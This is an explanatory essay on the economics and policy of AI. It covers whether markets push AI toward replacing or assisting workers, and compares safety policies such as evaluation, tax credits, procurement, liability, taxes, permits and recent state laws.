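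Worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. But the employees know more about the models than outsiders do, and they could lose money if their companies slow down. The companies' replies are mostly about what they might do, so delays they have already accepted are better evidence. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

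These decisions show that developers will accept some delay even when no law requires it, but not that they would accept a long delay while competitors carried on. A researcher quoted in Fortune (September 2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

A shared limit would reduce that fear. The leading companies have signed a joint letter on "pacing" development, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that they agree on a capability level beyond which further progress would require extra safety guarantees. No binding agreement exists, and each company would need a way to check that the others were keeping to one. Freedman points out that developers struggle to verify alignment even in their own models.

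## Do markets steer AI toward replacing workers or helping them?

When a company buys AI to do an employee's job, the employee may lose a lot but has no say in the purchase. Economists don't usually count that loss alone as a market failure, because the company and its customers may gain more than the employee loses. The market fails if companies replace workers even when the losses exceed the gains, or if inventors neglect AI that would make workers more valuable.

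### Profitable but barely productive

Suppose a company pays a customer service agent $50,000 a year plus 8 percent payroll tax, or $54,000 in all. An AI system does the work equally well for $49,000, which is also what it costs to provide. The company saves $5,000 by switching, whatever happens to the agent.

| What the agent does next | Company | Agent | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
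| Takes another job at $50,000 | +$5,000 | $0 | $0 | +$5,000 |
| Takes a job at $40,000 | +$5,000 | −$10,000 | −$800 | −$5,800 |
| Retires early and values the free time at $40,000 | +$5,000 | −$10,000 | −$4,000 | −$9,000 |

In the second row, the agent was earning $10,000 more than their next-best job would pay, perhaps because of a union. The company counts that $10,000 as a saving, but the money only moves from the agent to the company. In the third row, the company would also avoid payroll tax, which it pays on the agent's wages but not on the AI.

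The total would be worse if the agent's job loss also hurt other people. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) cites research linking job losses, especially when concentrated in one community, to early deaths, family breakdown and drug abuse.

If the agent's next job pays $40,000, the company profits from any AI that costs less than $54,000, but society gains only if it costs less than $43,200. AI that costs between those two amounts is an example of what Acemoglu calls "so-so automation", which Harré (2025) explains in *From Firms to Computation* is good enough for companies to adopt but not good enough to raise productivity much. If the AI cost $10,000 instead, the total gain would be $33,200, though the agent would still lose $10,000. So cheaper AI makes wasteful adoption less likely but doesn't help the person it replaces.

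Companies may even choose less efficient technology. In a 2020 draft of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz find that when workers have bargaining power, profit-seeking companies favour inventions that make workers easier to replace, even if production becomes somewhat less efficient. Malm similarly describes cotton manufacturers who preferred steam to cheaper water power.

### Acemoglu's case

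In *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation* (2021), Acemoglu argues that automation has been a major cause of inequality in the United States and of falling real wages for less-educated workers. He thinks AI could make both worse, or help to reverse them if governments redirect it. In *Distorted Innovation* (2023), he accepts that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment with new methods, but argues that the market can systematically push their work in the wrong direction. On this view, governments should change which kinds of innovation are profitable and leave the inventing to companies and scientists.

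Workers' share of the value added by American manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016, according to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson. Automation doesn't have to cause such a fall, since labour's share of American income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, when companies were also automating. The three economists attribute that rise to new kinds of skilled work, and cite an estimate that more than 60 percent of workers in 2018 had specialties that didn't exist in 1940. After 1980, though, much of the new work was in professional and managerial jobs, which few displaced factory and office workers could move into.

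They illustrate the choice with imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One shows an untrained person which screws to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's expertise. Another helps mechanics retrain to repair spacecraft, a growing field with very few experts. The economists expect too little investment in the second kind of tool, partly because companies see more profit in automation and partly because many AI researchers' highest goal is to build machines that outperform people at everything.

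They also argue that AI is better suited to helping workers than replacing them, because an automatic system has to be nearly flawless, while a doctor can benefit from an imperfect adviser. This is a good argument about unreliable AI, but it gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable.

The history shows that automation can hurt particular groups of workers for decades. It is weaker evidence that markets produced too much automation, because labour's share of income can also fall when machines are so productive that replacing workers makes most people better off.

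### Which inventions help workers

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) identifies three properties of an invention that matter for workers: whether it complements their labour, how well paid the affected workers are, and how much of the income from making the product goes to labour. On this view, an invention that raises demand for poorly paid care workers does more good than one that raises demand for surgeons.

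Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, adds that the effect on jobs also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI lets each bookkeeper serve twice as many clients, and the price of bookkeeping falls. If customers buy 30 percent more bookkeeping, the industry needs 35 percent fewer bookkeepers. If they buy three times as much, it needs 50 percent more.

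AI that makes workers more productive can therefore reduce their pay. In the 2020 draft, with equal amounts of labour and capital, relative pay follows this formula:

wage ÷ return on capital = (productivity of labour ÷ productivity of capital)^ρ

Korinek and Stiglitz consider it more realistic that labour and machines are complements, in which case the exponent ρ is negative. If ρ is −1, doubling the productivity of labour halves the ratio of wages to the return on capital, while doubling the productivity of machines doubles it. For example, a bakery with ten ovens and a baker for each needs only five bakers if each learns to run two ovens. If it buys ten more ovens instead, it needs twenty bakers.

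### Steering or sharing

Korinek and Stiglitz also model an economy that chooses what share of its tasks, A, to automate:

total income = (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A)

K and L are the amounts of capital and labour. Owners of capital receive a share A of total income, and workers receive the rest. If K is 40 and L is 60, automating 40 percent of tasks gives the highest total income, and a free market leads to exactly that level of automation.

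| Tasks automated | Total income | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 98 | 69 | 29 |
| 20% | 91 | 73 | 18 |

Automating 30 percent of tasks instead of 40 lowers the economy's income by 2 percent but raises workers' income by 14 percent. If a government could move money from owners to workers at no cost, it should instead let companies automate 40 percent and compensate workers, which could leave both groups better off.

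Real taxes and benefits waste some money because they cost money to run and discourage some work and investment. In the example, owners lose about 10.6 from steering and workers gain 8.5, so 20 percent of what owners lose is wasted. Steering is the cheaper way to help workers only if the safety net wastes more than that, which is why the 2026 paper finds that steering is worth more where safety nets are less efficient. Steering also becomes more wasteful as governments do more of it. Cutting automation from 30 percent to 20 percent wastes about 60 percent of what owners give up.

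The paper also finds that as technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first but fall after a critical threshold. This is plausibly because workers need extra wages more as they become poorer, but steering can add little once wages are very low. Raising pay by 10 percent adds $5,000 to a $50,000 salary but only $50 to a $500 one. If a machine can do any job for $1 an hour, employers have little reason to pay a person more for the same work.

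After that point, Korinek and Stiglitz recommend more redistribution, and technology that improves people's lives directly instead of making them more productive. Korinek wants governments to steer AI now while preparing ways to share income that doesn't come from work.

### Can anyone tell in advance?

In *Do we want less automation?*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply that automating one person's task can make another person more capable, so automation and help for workers aren't opposites. Their *Automation versus augmentation* gives the example of Almon Strowger, a nineteenth-century undertaker who discovered that a telephone operator was sending his customers to her husband's rival business. He and his colleagues invented an automatic switch, which threatened operators' jobs but also gave other small businesses a telephone service in which no operator could divert their calls.

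Taxis are a better-documented example. Drivers used to need detailed knowledge of a city, which phones now provide. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 to 780,000, while their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Newcomers who preferred driving to their other options gained, and they far outnumber the established drivers who lost. Automation doesn't fully explain these changes, though, because ride-hailing apps also let drivers avoid buying a taxi medallion, the licence that many cities required.

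Economists who want to steer technology disagree, even with hindsight, about whether navigation systems and ride-hailing count as helping workers. Korinek and Stiglitz's 2020 draft uses navigation systems as an example of AI that helps workers, because they let people who don't know an area well become drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues refuse to call ride-hailing "pro-worker" because it reduced the value of drivers' expertise.

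Predicting which kind of AI will spread is even harder. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two tools. One is an AI assistant that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work, and the other is an Amazon app that monitors delivery drivers and can fire them. They guess that the underlying technology is much the same, and admit that they can't forecast which design will prevail. An employer could also buy the assistant and use it the way Amazon uses its app.

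This objection is strong against officials approving or rejecting individual inventions, but weaker against removing a tax advantage for machines, which doesn't require anyone to predict what inventors will do. It also doesn't show that the market gets the balance right, because investors face the same uncertainty and have less reason than officials to care about wages.

### Wages and automation patents

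Steering can work only if inventors respond to the cost of labour. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Induced Automation Innovation*, using machinery patents from 3,236 companies between 1997 and 2011. They searched the text of European patents for terms such as "robot" to identify which categories of machinery involve automation, then counted each company's patents in those categories.

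Most of these companies sell machines to customers in several countries, so the relevant wages are those their customers pay. As in the study of fuel prices and car patents, the researchers estimated each company's markets from where it had sought patents before the period began.

They found that a 1 percent rise in the wages of low-skilled workers leads to 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. A 10 percent rise would therefore lead to roughly 20 to 60 percent more, while a 10 percent rise in fuel prices leads to about 10 percent more clean car patents. The same companies' other machinery patents didn't respond to wages, so a general boom in invention is an unlikely explanation.

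Policy changes had similar effects. Higher minimum wages led to more automation patents. Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 made low-skilled labour cheaper. Foreign companies that relied more on German customers then produced fewer automation inventions than those that relied on them less.

Higher wages for skilled workers had the opposite effect, reducing automation patents by a similar percentage, probably because companies need skilled people to use the machines. If so, raising or cutting a payroll tax that adds equally to the cost of all workers may have little effect on this kind of automation. A tax cut for low-paid jobs looks like a more promising way to discourage it.

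AI development may respond differently to wages, because AI can do much skilled work that the machines in this study couldn't. According to AlphaGalileo's *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, the researchers want further work on whether high-skilled wages affect AI development. Their results also don't show that companies automate too much. If workers are expensive because other employers need them, a machine that frees them for those jobs is useful.

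### What workers want and what start-ups build

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about how much they would like AI to take over particular tasks. The workers rated 844 tasks from 1 to 5, after thinking about whether they enjoyed each task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated. Separately, 52 AI experts judged how well existing AI could do the tasks.

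Workers on balance favoured automating 46 percent of the tasks, most commonly to free time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, they favoured automating only 17 percent. Workers were only slightly more likely to want to give up tasks that AI could do than tasks it couldn't (a correlation of 0.17).

The researchers then matched these tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor. Workers' wishes seem to have had little influence on what the start-ups built, because the average number of start-ups per task didn't differ significantly between tasks that workers wanted to automate and tasks that they had little wish to automate. The researchers describe a critical mismatch because 41 percent of the matches were with tasks in the second group, but most were with tasks in the first. Many of the start-ups aimed at software development and business analysis,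 which suggests that they went where they expected to find customers.

Even that conclusion is tentative. The study counted companies, not the money invested in them, and used an AI model to match each company to tasks based on the company's description. Its survey answers date from early 2025, when AI agents could do much less.

Use of AI didn't closely follow workers' wishes either. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 percent of use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. That share may be low because some of those occupations employ few people, or because their workers hadn't tried AI yet.

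What workers want also doesn't always match their interests. Someone may be glad to hand over a dull task without realising that it is most of what the employer pays for. The survey asked people to consider this risk, but they may not know how quickly AI is improving. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Hollywood screenwriters seem to have recognised this risk. They welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI that could write the stories.

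### When a lower price favours replacement

AI that does a whole job is a substitute for a worker, much as solar is a substitute for coal. An employer can switch to AI just because it is cheaper than a worker, without wanting to get rid of anyone, in the same way that a power company can switch to solar on price without caring about the climate.

A fall in price can also change which kind of AI a company buys. Suppose the company in the first example could instead buy an AI assistant for its customer service agent. The assistant costs a tenth as much as the full system and raises the agent's output by 20 percent. If each unit of extra output is worth what the company now pays the agent per unit, the extra output is worth $10,800 a year.

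| Price of the full system | Company's gain from replacing the agent | Company's gain from assisting the agent |
|---|---|---|
| $49,000 | $5,000 | $5,900 |
| $4,900 | $49,100 | $10,310 |

At the higher price, the company keeps the agent and buys the assistant. After the assistant and the AI that could replace the agent both become 90 percent cheaper, the company makes far more money by replacing the agent. A price drop that large is realistic, given how quickly AI of a given ability has become cheaper.

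The result depends on the AI being able to do the whole job. If customers with unusual complaints still need a person, the company has to keep some agents, and cheap AI may make each of them more valuable. If better service brings in enough new customers, the company may hire more agents.

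## Which policies could make the preferred AI the profitable one?

A government that wants safer AI, or AI that helps workers, can pay companies to supply it, charge them for the alternative or require it by law. Each approach needs a measure of what the government wants, and companies will try to satisfy that measure as cheaply as they can.

### Measurement and cheap oversight

Jacob Steinhardt, founder of the nonprofit research lab Transluce, argues in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* that regulators' main obstacle is a lack of tools. For example, oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. Steinhardt writes that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and that the EU began requiring satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels.

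Methane is an unusually easy case, though, because a leak has a location and an owner, and the owner can sell the gas saved by repairing it. There is no agreed unit for measuring deception by an AI system, and a developer may gain little by fixing it.

Steinhardt wants public ratings of AI systems for faults such as deception and flattery. Fuel efficiency became a selling point for carmakers once the EPA standardised its ratings, and AI companies already advertise their places on leaderboards. But developers largely decide how to measure their own systems, so they can choose tests that favour them.

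Good tests of AI agents are also expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, often spends months of staff time on one set of tests, because people have to attempt the same tasks for comparison and then read the results. Steinhardt's organization, Transluce, makes a tool called Docent to speed up this work, and he reports that its costs have fallen with use, as Wright's law would predict. This gives him a stake in the argument, but also direct experience of the problem.

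Trade secrets are another obstacle, since companies don't want outsiders to copy their models or training data. Steinhardt suggests that auditors could run their tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that lets them analyse a model without taking it away. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove facts about its training without revealing the details. Auditors would still need to know that the model they examined is the one customers use.

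Steinhardt writes that in an ideal world, evaluation becomes cheap and then "market forces and liability concerns handle the rest." Suppose a test has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that would cost $5 million to fix.

| | Flaw that harms customers | Flaw that harms outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm if nobody fixes it | $25 million | $200 million |
| Developer's share of the harm | $25 million | $2 million |
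| Would the developer fix it? | Yes | No |
| Value of the test to the developer | $2 million | $0 |

If the price of the test falls from $3 million to $300,000, the developer starts testing for the first flaw. It won't test for the second at any price, because it wouldn't act on the result. It may even prefer not to know, since a record of the flaw could help victims sue.

Steinhardt says most customers for evaluation want to check for toxic language, made-up facts and compliance with rules, while demand for tests of subtle deception is "still emerging". He compares this to solar power before its market took off. But solar panels gave their early buyers electricity, while a developer that tests for harm to outsiders gets mostly bad news. Cheap evaluation will probably make AI more reliable for customers without further policy. For other harms, it mainly helps by making the policies below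 easier to enforce.

### Paying for safety research

Arbel calls a set of rewards that could make safety profitable "catalytic regulation". The main one is a tax credit for safety research, which he developed with the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen. Under their plan, the government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. They favour the tax code partly because it can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable", which suits a government that wants to win a race with China.

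Their model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed where they spent it. Arbel thinks AI companies need the same kind of incentive. He writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured but gave the team only 1 or 2 percent.

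The comparison is weaker on measurement. Officials can count the patients with a rare disease and test a drug in a trial, but they have no similar test for whether research makes AI safer. Many safety scores rise with a model's general ability.

Arbel accepts that companies might claim the credit for product research, but argues that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, because they already have every reason to invest in their products and would be risking their reputations. But a company wouldn't need to divert anything if it could relabel work it had already planned, as one of AE Studio's readers feared.

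*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is meant to limit this problem. It would give a 25 percent tax credit to companies that spend more on safety than they did the year before, publish their findings and maintain a public safety policy. Requiring publication is a good condition because it lets other developers use the research, even if the company would have done it without the credit.

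The spending condition could work badly. The proposal leaves open whether the credit covers all of a company's safety spending or only the increase. Suppose a company spent $100 million last year:

- If the credit covers everything, the company can spend one more dollar this year and collect $25 million.
- If it covers only the increase, a company that goes up to $140 million and stays there gets $10 million once. Over ten years, that repays 2.5 percent of its extra spending.
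- Under the second version, a company that alternates between $200 million and nothing gets $50 million every other year, though it spends no more on average than before.

A baseline fixed for several years would reduce both problems, but the list of qualifying research would still be very broad. One of its eight areas, "Human-AI Collaboration", could cover much of the work of designing a chatbot.

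An ordinary tax credit also helps only companies that owe tax. Most major AI companies aren't yet profitable, so they would benefit little for now unless the government paid the credit in cash or let them save it for later years.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would handle the measurement problem by starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later, according to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed an early draft of their article. Their reason is that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. This approach is reasonable for a small credit, but a large one would attract more creative accounting before the tax authority learned to recognise it.

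### Rewarding buyers

The government could instead pay people to buy safer AI. Arbel proposes a credit of, say, 10 percent for customers who use certified models. He points out that tax advantages for efficient appliances led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products for American buyers, so a credit could influence developers that American law can't reach.

A credit for buying certified models could be expensive for what it achieves. If buyers responded as they do to price cuts by companies hosting open-weight models, a 10 percent credit would raise sales of certified models by about 12 percent. The government would pay about $11.20 for every $12 of sales that moved to certified models, because most of the money would go to people who had already chosen them. The response could easily be smaller, since switching models takes more work than switching hosts.

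Certification would also need tests for properties such as resistance to manipulation. If the standard never changed, developers would meet it and stop improving, as power companies did with scrubbers. Arbel suggests updating the standard once or twice a year.

Governments are large customers themselves. Under Arbel's "AI Safety Charter", companies with good safety records would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. American officials once helped solar power by buying early panels under steadily stricter terms. A developer could game the charter by selling the government a carefully tested model and everyone else a less carefully tested one.

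Arbel cites the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. But in that dispute, the government punished Anthropic for refusing on safety grounds. An administration can use its purchasing power to reward whatever it wants, which may not be safety.

An advance purchase commitment would bind the government more firmly. The government would promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if someone makes one that meets a specification. Operation Warp Speed used federal purchasing in a related way to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. Suppose a method for detecting hidden goals in AI models would cost $100 million to develop and has a 25 percent chance of working. A company would need a promise of at least $400 million to take the risk.

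The government pays nothing for failures and doesn't have to decide which research counts as safety. But it must specify success in advance, which was easier for vaccines. If it tested the method on models in which researchers had planted goals, a company could build a detector that found those goals but missed ones that arose naturally. Keeping some tests secret would help.

Arbel also proposes a presidential medal for safety research, and argues that companies can't fake the achievement needed to win their peers' respect. He notes that workplaces in a voluntary American safety programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. But safe employers are more likely to join such a programme, so the programme's award may have caused little of the difference.

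Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a slightly more cautious developer can backfire in a race, so Arbel may be too optimistic in describing these rewards as having little downside.

### Charging for harm after it happens

Liability law lets victims sue a developer whose AI injures them, which gives the developer a reason to prevent harm without officials having to decide how. Oil companies pay for spills in the same way, but no court has made emitters pay for most of the damage from climate change, partly because nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power plant.

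For the worst accidents, liability fails because a company can't pay more than it has:

expected damages = chance of disaster × the smaller of the harm and the company's worth

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would halve the risk.

| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
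|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected damages for the developer | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |

The safeguard's value to society is more than twice its price, but the developer won't buy it. Tripling the damages that courts award wouldn't change that, because the developer already stands to lose everything it has. The developer would buy the safeguard out of self-interest if the price fell below $250 million a year.

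A developer could also make the problem worse deliberately, by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

Insurance makes developers pay part of the cost of an accident in advance, through premiums. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer and charge less for good safeguards. In the example, though, the law would have to require about $350 billion of coverage before the safeguard paid for itself. Few insurers could credibly promise that much, and they have no record of past AI disasters to base premiums on. Insurance is better suited to smaller, more frequent accidents.

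*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a proposal by Dean Ball to protect developers from lawsuits over misuse of their products if they obtain a private safety certificate. This would reward certification but remove part of the incentive to prevent harm, so it would do good only if the certification standards were strict. Certifiers who compete for developers' business may be tempted to make them lenient.

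The other arrangement works like a bottle deposit. A developer pays in advance and gets its money back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. Michigan's bottle deposits achieved a 95 percent return rate within a year. A deposit could work well for moderate accidents, because the developer would have to show that its model caused no problems, instead of victims having to show that it did. But it would give the developer a reason to hide problems until the period ended. It also adds no incentive to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway.

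### Taxes and permits

Taxing a developer before any accident avoids the limit on what it could pay afterward. If the developer in the example owed a yearly tax equal to the expected harm, the safeguard would cut that tax from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the developer would spend the $2 billion to install it. But if officials put the risk at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the saving would fall to $500 million and the developer would skip the safeguard. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes estimates of catastrophic risk as "inherently speculative", so nobody could set this tax with much confidence.

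Governments could tax something easier to count, such as tokens, computing or electricity. These taxes fall equally on safe and dangerous models, and companies can avoid some of them. A tax on tokens sold to customers doesn't cover training, and it encourages large companies to build their own models. A tax on rented computing encourages companies to own data centres. If only "AI activity" is taxable, companies will describe their work as something else. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing companies that market themselves as selling AI, which would at least make it more expensive to exaggerate claims about AI.

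They also discuss lower taxes for models that do well on safety tests. This ties the tax more closely to safety, but developers could train for the tests.

A token tax could also discourage companies from replacing workers. In the earlier example of a customer service agent, a 10 percent tax cuts the company's gain from a $49,000 replacement system from $5,000 to $100, while its gain from an AI assistant falls only from $5,900 to $5,410. Once AI is 90 percent cheaper, the same tax takes only $490 from a gain of $49,100. The tax would then have to be almost nine times the price of the AI to make the company keep the agent. A tax that high would also stop many useful applications, so taxes on AI are probably a better way to pay for support for displaced workers than to prevent displacement.

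Taxes can pay for oversight too. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation got at most $10 million in the 2026 budget. The US already charges tobacco companies for the cost of regulating them. Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

Raising the price of computing to slow an AI race is riskier. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes a model by the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which more competitors make the race more dangerous. When there are only a few competitors, giving them more resources can make the race safer, because they can invest in both speed and safety. The economists also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, which could lead private developers to be more careful.

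Tradable permits are the other way to put a price on harm in advance. Bornstein and Bedi propose them for the computing that companies use to answer customers' requests. Each company would get free allowances and could sell any it didn't need. In a simplified version of their model, a company's use of computing is proportional to:

1 ÷ √(cost of computing + price of a permit)

If a permit costs as much as the computing, use of computing falls by 29 percent. This figure is based on a fixed number of allowances for each company, but the actual proposal would give more allowances to companies that use more computing. That would weaken the incentive to use less computing, though companies would still gain by using less electricity for the same amount of it.

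The proposal targets energy use and access for small companies, not safety. Safety permits would need a unit of risk that companies could trade. Sulphur permits worked because officials could measure each ton leaving a smokestack, but nobody can say how many risky chatbots pose as much risk as one model that helps to design a weapon.

Politics may matter as much as measurement. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that carbon prices were hard to enact and often full of loopholes, so climate policy became a patchwork of standards, subsidies and research grants. The essay predicts the same for AI policy, and argues that safe AI is unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI, as solar became cheaper than coal.

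### Three state laws

A rule can create demand for safety directly, as the Clean Air Act did for scrubbers. On 29 September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first American state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, which it amended in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
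|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law also protects whistleblowers.

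Legislators weakened both laws before they passed or took effect. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and limited the reporting duty for some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. It also left out the independent audits included in earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York originally set penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

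The remaining penalties are tiny for these companies. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer $83 million. If the developer's own plan required that delay, the penalty for breaking the plan might be $1 million. The developer would probably worry more about bad publicity, and victims could use the violation as evidence in court.

The laws also give developers a reason to promise little, because a pledge to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a pledge to stop training at a certain level of danger. The revenue threshold spares small companies from paperwork, but it lets a new company with a very dangerous model and few customers avoid the main duties.

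Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits start in 2028. This law is the closest of the three to a scrubber rule, because developers will have to buy something they might not otherwise want. Auditors will have steady customers for the cheap evaluation tools that Steinhardt hopes for. But if developers can choose their auditors, auditors who find fewer problems may get more work.

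A company will invest in better audits only if it expects the law to survive. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Trump administration wants one federal law instead of differing state laws. A weak federal law that overrode the states could prevent a market for auditing from forming, much as Congress destroyed the expected market for cheap scrubbers in 1990. New York's law could also become stricter. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

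### Lessons from energy policy

Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, draws four lessons for AI from energy and climate policy:

- **Act on small chances of catastrophe.** The economist Martin Weitzman argued that even an unlikely climate disaster could justify strong policies. The same reasoning applies to AI, where some experts expect the danger within years instead of decades.
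- **Give local people a say and a share.** Towns often accept coal mines and oil wells because they bring jobs and tax revenue. Local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of American data centres.
- **Save some of the profits for the public.** Norway and Alaska put oil money into permanent funds, and a token tax could supply a similar fund for AI.
- **Plan for job losses early.** Options include wage insurance, wider public health coverage and training for growing industries.

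The first lesson supports rules that apply before an accident, since courts can't undo a catastrophe. The other three are mostly about sharing the gains and losses from AI. Policies based on them could make AI more acceptable to voters and protect people who lose their jobs, but would do little to change which kind of AI is most profitable.

The institute adds that many good energy policies, including a carbon price, still haven't passed at the federal level. The AI policies most likely to pass may likewise be those that cost companies least, such as tax credits and disclosure rules. These could still be useful first steps if they fund better tests and train people to run them, because a later government could then enforce stricter rules.
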